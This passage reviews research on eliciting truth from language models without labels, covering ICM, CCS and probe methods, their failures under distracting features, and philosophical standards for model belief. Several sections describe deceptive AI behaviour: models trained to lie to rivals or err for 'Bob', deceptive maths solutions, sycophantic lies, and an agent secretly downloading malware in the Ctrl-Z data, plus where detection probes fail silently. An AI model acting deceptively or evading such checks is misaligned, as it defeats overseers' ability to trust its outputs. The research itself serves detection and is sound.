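According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule used for TruthfulQA contained information about the correct labels. The TruthfulQA result would otherwise be the most interesting of the four, because the benchmark tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The rule in this experiment was that two answers to a question must have the same label if their golden labels match and different labels if they differ. An ordinary rule would be that two conflicting answers can't both be true.

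For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The benchmark gives the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same golden label, so the rule required ICM to label all four true or all four false. A model that has learned only that London is a capital could then label all four correctly. The answers also contradict one another, so even a model that has learned nothing about London could assign a low probability to "all true".

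The size of this effect is unknown, and it may explain little of the 90.9%. But it weakens the comparison with CCS, which did not use the rule, and it means we can't conclude from the TruthfulQA result that mutual predictability alone separates truth from popular error. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule in their TruthfulQA experiments to make the results comparable, so some of their gains there may also come from the leak.

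They add that all these tests were unusually easy. The datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false items, every item had an objective answer, and no other feature stood out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes tests that remove some of these advantages.

### Moral judgements and the opinions of groups

Other researchers have had more success with ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to moral judgements with four base models. On a sample of 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it's polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on the human ones.

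Results varied by type of judgement. Mistral 7B's accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 67% to 96%, but on utilitarian questions, which ask the model to pick the more pleasant of two situations, it rose only from 49% to 60%. The benchmarks count people's judgements as correct, so a high score means that a model has learned what people tend to judge, whether or not those judgements are right.

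Alizadeh and colleagues also checked whether models affirm the same human rights for 213 groups of people. The base models failed in 11.97% of cases, the chat models in 9.85%, and ICM in 4.1%. This test may suit ICM particularly well, because when most groups in the list have a right, the most predictable label for the next group is that it has the right too.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as people in a given country or supporters of a US political party. On an international opinion survey, the larger Llama model was 71.7% accurate using examples labelled by ICM and 71.2% accurate using examples with the real survey answers. On a US survey, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Feng had also worked on the original ICM paper.

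Mahbub and colleagues repeated the test with random errors. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent led to accuracy about eight points lower on both surveys. On the international survey, these labels were no more useful than giving the model no examples. They conclude that coherence, not accuracy, drives the improvement. But their comparison keeps accuracy fixed, so although it shows that coherence matters, it can't rule out that accuracy matters too.

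Another of their experiments suggests that accuracy matters a great deal. ICM predicted Nigerian opinions poorly, perhaps because the training text contained too little about them. Mahbub and colleagues supplied real survey answers to the four questions the model was least sure of and ran ICM again. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random. Yet the coherence score fell after they added the four answers, so the more coherent labelling had described Nigerian opinion less accurately.

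Mahbub and colleagues also tried six models from three families. In most cases, ICM's labels provided most of the benefit of real ones, but they made the small model OLMo-3-7B worse on three of the four datasets.

### Coherence as joint probability

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a theory of why such methods can work. It considers complete sets of answers, with one answer to each question. The coherence of a set is the logarithm of its joint probability under a model:

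*χ* = log₂ *p*(*a*₁) + log₂ *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ *p*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

Each answer depends only on the ones before it. If the model follows the rules of probability exactly, the order of the questions doesn't affect the total. Real language models follow them only approximately, and nobody has established how large the error is.

The paper illustrates the idea with two questions about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest put either mustard or something else on burgers, and either ketchup or something else on fries, with each of the four combinations equally common:

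| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the probability of choosing mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries together is only 0.175, while the probability of choosing mayonnaise for both is 0.3. The most coherent pair therefore contains neither of the answers that are most likely individually.

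Coherence in this sense also measures how briefly one can describe a set of answers. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely sets and long ones to unlikely sets, and the ideal length in bits is −*χ*. Describing mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits, while describing mustard and ketchup takes 2.51. A set of answers that follows a simple pattern the model has learned has a short description, just as "all the even numbers up to 100" is shorter than a list of 50 unrelated numbers.

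Finding the most coherent set directly would mean comparing every combination of answers. The paper instead uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others. If it is set to strongly favour likely answers, most of the sets it produces will eventually be highly coherent. A debate between two copies of a model, in which each revises its argument after reading the other's, is a special case with two questions. Bootstrapping is approximately the same procedure under some conditions.

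### How this differs from mutual predictability

ICM is closely related to this procedure, but its score conditions each label on all the others rather than only on the ones before it. In the sauce example, the two measures agree. Given mayonnaise on one food, mayonnaise on the other is certain, so the mutual predictability of that pair is zero, the highest possible value. Given ketchup on fries, mustard on burgers has a probability of 0.5, and vice versa, so the mutual predictability of mustard and ketchup is log₂ 0.5 + log₂ 0.5, or −2.

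But suppose that only 1% of people choose mayonnaise for both, and each of the other four combinations has a probability of 0.2475. Coherence now favours mustard and ketchup by a wide margin. Mutual predictability still favours mayonnaise, because each mayonnaise answer makes the other certain. It measures how strongly the answers support one another but does not account for how unlikely the whole set is. A conspiracy theory could score well on mutual predictability if each claim made the others easy to predict, even if almost nobody believed any of them.

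The paper argues that the two measures are usually close when the list of questions is long and the questions are weakly related. Once the model has seen enough of the other answers, a few more barely change its predictions, so predicting from all of them gives nearly the same result as predicting from only the earlier ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theory treats coherence as protection against overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Suppose a researcher knows the correct answers to *N* randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − *δ*, a set of answers has an accuracy on all the questions that differs from its accuracy on the known ones by at most

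√((−2*χ* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*).

With 1,000 known answers and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is about 32 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits to describe, and 11 points for one that takes 10 bits. The more coherent set is less likely to fit the known answers by luck.

This result holds for any prior, meaning any probability distribution over sets of answers that the researcher fixes beforehand. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.5, shows that a certain lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that produced the correct answers. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode answers using the prior instead of the true distribution. (The published formula has a sign error in another term, but that term is the same for every prior.) The paper argues that a pretrained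 language model is the closest prior available because it has learned from so much text.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that log₂(1/*δ*) is much larger than the description length of the answers. If the answers take 100 bits to describe, log₂(1/*δ*) could be 1,000, which makes *δ* about 10⁻³⁰¹. The theorem is therefore about outcomes too rare for anyone ever to observe. At that value of *δ*, the bound subtracts √(2,000/*N*) from the accuracy, where *N* is the number of known answers, so the bound gives no guarantee when *N* is below 2,000.

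The paper acknowledges that raising a lower bound on accuracy doesn't necessarily raise accuracy itself, because actual accuracy may be far above the bound. A method with the best worst-case accuracy can also be less accurate than others in typical cases. The paper doesn't experimentally compare coherence with other protections against overfitting.

The theorem also assumes that the researcher has some correct answers, whereas ICM uses none. The paper connects the two by treating the model's original training text as the known answers. By the rules of probability,

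log *p*(new | old) + log *p*(old) = log *p*(new) + log *p*(old | new),

where "old" is the training text and "new" is the set of answers to choose. The training text is fixed, so choosing the answers that are likeliest given the text also maximizes the right-hand side. That side rewards answers that are simple and that make the training text likely.

The stronger Conjecture 5.9 is that, with the right number of unlabelled questions, maximizing coherence alone becomes equivalent to balancing accuracy on known answers against simplicity. The argument for it depends on the assumptions that a model's total training loss grows in proportion to its accuracy times the number of examples, and that certain averages converge as the number of questions grows. The paper proves neither assumption and presents the conjecture as a source of intuition.

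### Experiments and over-optimization

The first experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. When a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rated the solutions one at a time, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. The researchers then calculated how much more likely a group of about five related solutions was together than separately, and the honest solutions scored higher.

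The paper suggests that a false solution can look plausible on its own but must avoid truths that related solutions would bring up. It claims that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. This claim is too strong, because the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe would also give plausible and connected answers. The solutions in the experiment were deceptive on request, so a model trained to deceive might be harder to catch.

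In the second experiment, a Llama model with one billion parameters answered 100 GSM8K problems and revised its answers over 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On problems not used in the sampling, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%.

However, accuracy did not rise steadily. The best round from each run averaged 45.9%, about ten points higher than at the end. Part of this difference is luck, since picking the best of 40 noisy results inflates the average. But the researchers also saw some runs collapse onto a narrow set of answers. They reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original distribution. They also recommend stopping early, which again requires some way to check the answers.

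A third experiment compared base models and chat models as priors. The researchers measured the coherence of text from eight chatbots and compared it with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the response they prefer. As the prior models grew larger, coherence tracked these ratings better under base models than under chat models. This is consistent with the theory, which holds that pretrained models make better priors, but people's votes are an imperfect measure of truth, and eight chatbots are a very small sample.

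In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling, the style of the science answers became more like that of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually called it an invitation to explore "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, and so easier to predict from one another, without becoming better explanations. The researchers say they chose the example that showed this effect most clearly.

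### Whether the supervision is already in the model

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, methods like ICM seem to work without supervision only because the supervision happened earlier, when people wrote the text the model was trained on. Much of that text is correct, and it includes worked sums, corrected mistakes and arguments about what is polite or harmful. ICM uses this information, so nobody has to label examples for the task at hand.

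The experiments largely fit this explanation. ICM did well on school maths, everyday morality and US opinions, which people often write about. It failed on an invented preference for poems about the sun, which the model could not have learned from any text, and did badly on Nigerian opinions until people supplied a few real answers. Larger models, which learn more from their training text, usually did better. Wen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models had instead memorized the benchmarks, partly because the unaided Llama models scored only 48% to 60%, although the flawed prompts may have lowered those scores a little.

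The same explanation implies a limit, because training text contains misconceptions as well as facts, and both can be coherent. However, the paper argues that most false sets of answers conflict with the training text and so have low coherence. It also argues that the model need not be fully truthful to begin with, as long as the true set of answers is more coherent than an average set drawn from the model.

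That condition doesn't guarantee that the search finds the truth. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to a set of answers based on a popular misconception, 0.3 to the true set, and 0.01 to each of 30 others. The average coherence of a set drawn from this model is about −3.0, and the true set has −1.7, so it easily meets the condition. But the misconception has −1.3, so a search for the most coherent set will choose it. The search is sure to find the truth only if the true set is more coherent than every false one.

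That probably holds for arithmetic, because correct sums follow one system and mistakes vary, but it may not hold for questions on which many people share the same error. The paper leaves open whether a pretrained model contains enough information to pick out a single best set of answers. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to elicit knowledge beyond what humans have, since a mistaken human belief can be both consistent and salient.

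## What the methods find when another feature stands out more than truth

Many features besides popular misconceptions can stand out more in a model than truth does. Farquhar and colleagues proved that many features can be as consistent as truth, but their theorems don't show which one a real probe will find. To test this, they inserted competing features into the questions and checked which feature each method found.

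### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with the principal-component method and with k-means, which sorts the contrast pairs into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, so each CCS run began from different weights. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss, but Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50.

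The first experiment tested whether the methods could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews was high before this change but fell to 50% after it. The principal-component method and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by the last word instead. Many of the CCS runs also sorted them this way, some with 100% accuracy.

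The distracting words didn't always determine what the methods found. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, the principal-component method and k-means still found the right topics in Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. The words also had less effect on results from the instruction-trained T5.

The words "Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to appear in a real dataset, so the second experiment used an opinion. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. A single mention of her view was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the original T5, while the instruction-trained T5 took about five. Probes trained with labels still predicted the review's sentiment,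 so the activations still contained the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matched the one at the end of the text, rather than an opinion.

The third experiment avoided this problem because Alice never stated a view on the text being classified. In the prompt, she classified three texts by topic and gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. With Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS runs gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, but did well on other topics. The principal-component method and k-means mostly gave the right answer for companies too. All the methods did well on the instruction-trained T5.

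In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues planted no distracting feature. They used TruthfulQA to compare three prompts that an ordinary user might choose. Accuracy on Chinchilla improved when the prompt included instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not it attributed them to a "Professor Smith". Differences between prompts were less systematic for the other models. The researchers argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. This argument goes slightly too far, because a prompt can also change what the model works out about a question. But without labels, a researcher has no principled way to choose the prompt.

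### Removing a distraction before fitting the probe

The word "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so it is puzzling that it could distract CCS. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this happens because models also represent combinations of features.

Suppose one activation is 1 for texts that combine "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. In a "Banana" pair, the "positive" text gives 1 and the "negative" text gives −1, and in a "Shed" pair these values are reversed. So the activation takes opposite values within each pair, as truth does. Its average over the "positive" texts is 0, so subtracting the averages, as CCS does, leaves it unchanged.

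Laurito and colleagues tried to remove such features by clustering. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair. Truth should cancel out, because one text is true and the other false, but "Banana" remains because it is in both. An algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, and the researchers normalise the activations separately within each group. In a group of only "Banana" pairs, the activation above averages 1 for the "positive" texts and −1 for the "negative" ones, so subtracting these averages leaves 0 everywhere. The truth feature remains as long as the group contains both positive and negative reviews.

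They tested this method, called Cluster-Norm, mainly on Mistral 7B:

| Distraction and probe | Standard normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Probe fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words, top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion, CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion, top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

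Cluster-Norm did not make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the Professor Smith prompt. With Cluster-Norm, it scored 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues had expected this because these prompts contain no distracting feature that varies between questions.

They also found that the distractions had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral followed Alice's stated opinion, although most had near-chance accuracy on the reviews. The result for her implied opinion didn't replicate on any of the three models they tried.

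The method did worse in a later test on maths problems in which a professor endorsed one of two answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that it did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal-component method on these problems. This may be because the professor named a different number in each problem. Prompts that repeat the same sentence about Alice should form two neat clusters, but these prompts might not.

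### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the prompts but not the models. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues instead trained models to answer wrongly in certain contexts. They trained eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained them to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. For example, with Bob in the prompt, some models learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

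Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's. They wanted to know whether a probe would still find the right answer when the model's output was wrong and the question was harder than any used for fitting. As a lower reference point, they used a probe fitted to Bob's mistaken answers, which had an AUC of 0.53 on the correct answers. The upper one was a probe fitted to correct answers with Alice's name, which reached 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each method closed:

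| Probe | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs with labels (logistic regression) | 75% | Not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component | 54% | 36% |

The best probe closed 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79. It closed 89% when Mallen and colleagues used questions of every difficulty. The models' activations therefore still contained much of the truth even when the models gave Bob's answers.

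The main attraction of unsupervised methods is that researchers can fit them directly on hard questions without knowing the answers, but the last column shows that doing so made them much worse. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and the principal-component method "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". One possible reason is that correct answers and the model's own answers are the same in Alice's contexts but can differ in the full dataset, so a method fitted there could pick up either one.

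Differences in wording had a similar effect. When Mistral's prompts were written in at least ten styles instead of one, the share of the gap that CCS closed fell from 67% to about zero, and the share for the principal-component method fell from 59% to 6%. The share for the probe fitted with labels on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", raised the share to 52% for CCS and 64% for the principal-component method.

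The choice of layer mattered too. Probes in the middle layers usually still found the right answer when Bob's name appeared, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing is at least 95% as large as the best layer's. For example, if the best layer has an AUC of 0.90 on the fitting task, they would use the first layer with at least 0.88. This rule requires labels, but only for questions that people can answer.

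CCS and the principal-component method were less accurate than probes fitted with labels but had the advantage of being more predictable. They rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their accuracy with Alice's name was a good guide to their accuracy with Bob's.

### Probes fitted only on truthful answers

If a researcher fits a probe only on examples the model answers correctly, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model will give" have identical labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a simple game in which the prompt states a secret digit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the secret digit and tell a rival the other one. Jayabahu trained the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by rewarding it for playing well, and continued until it lied to every rival.

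At the final layer, a probe fitted with the correct digits on conversations with allies had an AUC of only 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards, which is what a probe for the answer required by the game would do. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. A score far below chance therefore doesn't show that a model has lost or hidden the truth. In earlier layers, even the probe fitted only on allies reached 1.000, which supports Mallen and colleagues' advice to avoid late layers.

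The successful probe needed labelled examples of the model lying, which people may not have. It also used about twice as many examples. Because the prompt states the digit, the probe may have detected a copy of the input rather than something the model had computed.

Jayabahu also found that checking a probe on truthful answers may not reveal the problem. On one prompt for Llama 3.1, two probes were 100% accurate with allies, but with rivals one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

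Fitting probes on more varied examples can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Probes fitted on one type of truth generally worked on the others but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe fitted on all the types together did well on each. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and other types of truth in base models than in chat models, so training a model as an assistant may separate sycophancy from the other types.

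*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) nevertheless finds some overlap between lying and sycophancy. Earlier truth probes had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.62 on sycophancy in chat models, but a probe restricted to features that lying and sycophancy share reached 0.83 on Gemma. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which probes fitted on a single task failed on others, while probes fitted on more than 40 varied datasets did better. All of these improvements depend on labels.

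### Maths answers, political statements and rude comments

For their 2026 stress tests, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets closer to the problems people would want unsupervised elicitation for. They tested CCS, the principal-component method and several prompting methods, including bootstrapping. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which fits a probe on easy questions with known answers in the hope that it will work on hard ones. Their easy questions asked which of two numbers was larger.

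In their tests, Canavan and colleagues gave the unsupervised probes an advantage by using labels to find the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems and to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

The first tests added a distracting feature to GSM8K. The model was given one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem and had to judge which was better. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In another, one solution contained extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks. In a third, one solution was in the past or future tense.

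The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within five points of their usual accuracy with extra punctuation, and within two with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion had a larger effect because agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. They inferred this from the results and didn't measure salience separately, so researchers can't use the explanation to predict which features of a new dataset will cause trouble.

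The next tests used rival features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for whether it is correct and another for its political leaning, and the two are unrelated in this dataset. With a prompt about political leaning, all the methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, all the methods except probes that combined many principal components still matched the political labels better.

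CCS depends on whatever varies most in the activations, but prompting, which uses the model's own answer to an explicit question, had the same problem. Salience may be only part of the explanation. The model had only eight billion parameters and may have lacked the information to classify many of the claims as true or false, while a statement's political leaning is often clear from its wording.

That excuse is less convincing for Civil Comments, a collection of readers' comments on news articles. The question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, which the model could judge from the comment itself. Every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the labels for sexual explicitness.

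### Training data with mostly one answer

Unsupervised methods would be useful for finding rare events, such as a few harmful actions among thousands of safe ones. But CCS needs questions with a mix of answers, because subtracting the averages removes the truth signal if every question has the same answer.

Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. Compared with training on balanced data, CCS and the principal-component method did much worse when all the solutions were correct, as expected, but about as well or better when all were incorrect.

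This is surprising because the subtraction should remove truth in both cases. One possible explanation is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. The subtraction removes the average level of wrongness but leaves these differences, which a probe could still use to find the right direction. Correct solutions might differ less in this respect. Nobody has tested this explanation, so it's unclear whether all-incorrect data would work elsewhere.

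The results were worse on Ctrl-Z, a dataset of computer commands. Each example is a sequence of ten commands from an AI agent that was either doing its job or secretly trying to download and run malware. The methods had to rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones after fitting on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Performance was low even when half the data was safe. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to rival features such as the length of the answer.

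With 99% or 100% safe examples, only easy-to-hard generalisation had an AUC above 0.75. This method learns only from comparisons of numbers, so it never uses the unbalanced data. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. A probe fitted on the sizes of numbers could therefore recognise malware, which is the best evidence in the study that labels for easy questions can help with quite different ones. The smaller model's weak result shows that such transfer isn't reliable.

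### Confidence about questions with no right answer

When a question has no answer that a model could know, a good elicitation method should give an intermediate score. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. They wanted correct solutions to score high, incorrect ones low, and opinions in between.

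They measured how much of the variation in all the scores came from the maths solutions. Let *G* be the variance of the maths scores, *P* the variance of the scores for political opinions, and *d* the difference between the two averages. With equally many items of each kind, the measure is

(*G*/2) / (*G*/2 + *P*/2 + *d*²/4).

When *G* is 1, the measure is 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score. It is 50% if the opinions' scores have the same average as the maths solutions' scores and vary as much. It is 33% if every opinion gets the same score and that score is 2 away from the maths average, because the method is then mostly separating politics from maths.

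Some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60% on this measure. CCS largely separated the examples by subject. Bootstrapping did well on the maths but, according to Canavan and colleagues, classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe fitted with labels, including a target of 0.5 for every opinion, did much better, so the activations contained the information needed to tell these cases apart.

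A score near 1 from one of these methods may mean that the model has strong evidence for a claim, or that the claim resembles others on the same side of a political divide.

### Ensembles and easy questions

Canavan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was an ensemble that combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least one would track truth even if another feature was more salient. The probes were either random directions or the leading principal components.

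One version added the probes to an ensemble one at a time. It added a probe's scores unchanged if the probe agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and with the sign reversed otherwise. This stops probes from cancelling one another out, but it can't correct the ensemble when most of them have picked up the same feature instead of truth.

Another version weighted each probe by its AUC on easy questions, *A*, with the weight proportional to e^(10(*A* − 0.5)). A probe with an AUC of 0.9 therefore gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. But if the other 127 probes in an ensemble were all at chance, the good probe would still have only 30% of the total weight. Probes along directions with more variation also produce larger scores and so have more influence. Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling the probes to remove this effect, but this made the results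 worse on the problems with the professor.

The second remedy was a hybrid probe, which minimises a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary loss on the easy questions with known answers. CCS should find features that matter in the hard dataset, while the easy labels should rule out those unrelated to truth.

Both remedies sometimes helped. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods to favour factual correctness over political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't solve the same problem on Civil Comments. An ensemble of principal components weighted by easy questions also did poorly on the maths solutions in the test with political opinions. No method did well on all three types of challenge.

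Easy labels can only rule out features that give wrong answers on the easy questions. A question about which of two numbers is larger doesn't mention a professor, so a probe that follows both truth and the professor's opinion can answer it correctly. Ruling out this probe would require labels for cases where the professor is wrong, and researchers would have to suspect the professor's opinion is a problem before they could collect them. Canavan and colleagues also tried a wider range of easy datasets in preliminary tests and got similar results.

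Their study didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, and it used bootstrapping in place of the full ICM search. The models all came from one 2024 family, and stronger models might represent truth more prominently. The study also didn't consider a model that deliberately interferes with attempts to read its knowledge.

### Failures without an answer key

We know that the methods failed on LIAR because we can compare their answers with fact-checkers' labels. Without those labels, a developer would have seen only a low loss and confident answers that seldom contradicted each other. Comparing several methods might not have raised suspicion either. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the principal-component method agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent, so they can make the same mistakes.

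Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent. They give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could check the method on real cases, and its success on school maths would be little evidence that it worked on them. A developer might discover the fault only after it had caused serious harm. The researchers recommend testing new methods on datasets that imitate the difficulties of the intended use, though they warn that real tasks may have other, unforeseen difficulties.

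One such test is to plant a distraction, as Farquhar and colleagues did. If adding Alice's opinion changes a probe's answers, those answers don't depend on truth alone. But answers that stay the same might still depend on political leaning, because the test covers only the features researchers think to plant.

Another approach is to check whether a feature affects the model's behaviour. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method for locating features that seem to carry knowledge, then using causal tests to separate them from chance correlations. According to its abstract, the method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. But researchers can calculate such a figure only if they know the right answers.

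Mallen and colleagues tried to detect untrustworthy answers without finding the correct ones. They recorded the outputs of probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question that produced an unusual combination of outputs. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUC of up to 0.95, although the detector had seen no examples of Bob's mistakes. This method could flag some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. But it needs trusted cases for comparison, so it wouldn't reveal a misleading feature already present in them.

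## When a consistent internal answer counts as a belief

A probe can find the right answer in a model's activations without finding what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster makes accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they aren't his opinions, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Researchers likewise fit a probe to give right answers, and the probe may get those answers from information that the model uses in some other way.

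### Whether a model can have beliefs at all

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs at all. In 2021, Bender and others described them as "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model on its own only represents which words tend to follow others. In his view, it contains knowledge the way an encyclopedia does, but makes no judgements.

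Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, keeping track of what is true can help a model predict text.

This makes belief possible but not certain. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that forming beliefs brings no advantage in some environments, so they treat the question as largely empirical. They also admit that they haven't fully answered the worry that a language model's predictions might not come from anything like a model of the world.

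### Four standards

The same two philosophers later proposed standards for deciding the question. According to Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, an internal representation is more belief-like the better it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, gives the same reading for sentences with the same meaning, and also works for sentences built with "not", "and" and "or".
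- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in a way appropriate to belief, when it produces text.

A probe that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023 meets only some of these conditions. When Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed it and trained it on other subjects, it classified more than 80% of scientific facts correctly, which is evidence of accuracy and some uniformity. But it failed on sentences containing "not", so it lacked coherence.

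No single condition, such as accuracy or coherence, is enough for a consistent internal answer to count as a belief. Researchers can test accuracy only on claims whose truth they know, and among those, the true claims may also be the ones that are easy to verify online. They can test coherence without knowing the answers, but too many features other than truth pass that test too.

Herrmann and Levinstein chose these standards partly for practical reasons. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but they require uniformity because researchers could not otherwise read its beliefs on new subjects. They also considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since a model trained on bad evidence might reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

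### Statements containing "not"

For their 2023 tests, Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. They fitted probes to labelled statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and tested them on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The ranges cover three late layers:

| Statements tested | Statements used for fitting | Facts | Companies |
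|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Affirmative, other subjects | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | Affirmative, other subjects | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | Affirmative, all subjects, plus negated statements on the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

For the test in the last row, the probes had been trained on the affirmative version of every statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only coincided with truth in the original data. However, in their test on negated facts, only about 3% of the training data consisted of negated statements, so the probes could fit nearly all of it without learning how "not" works.

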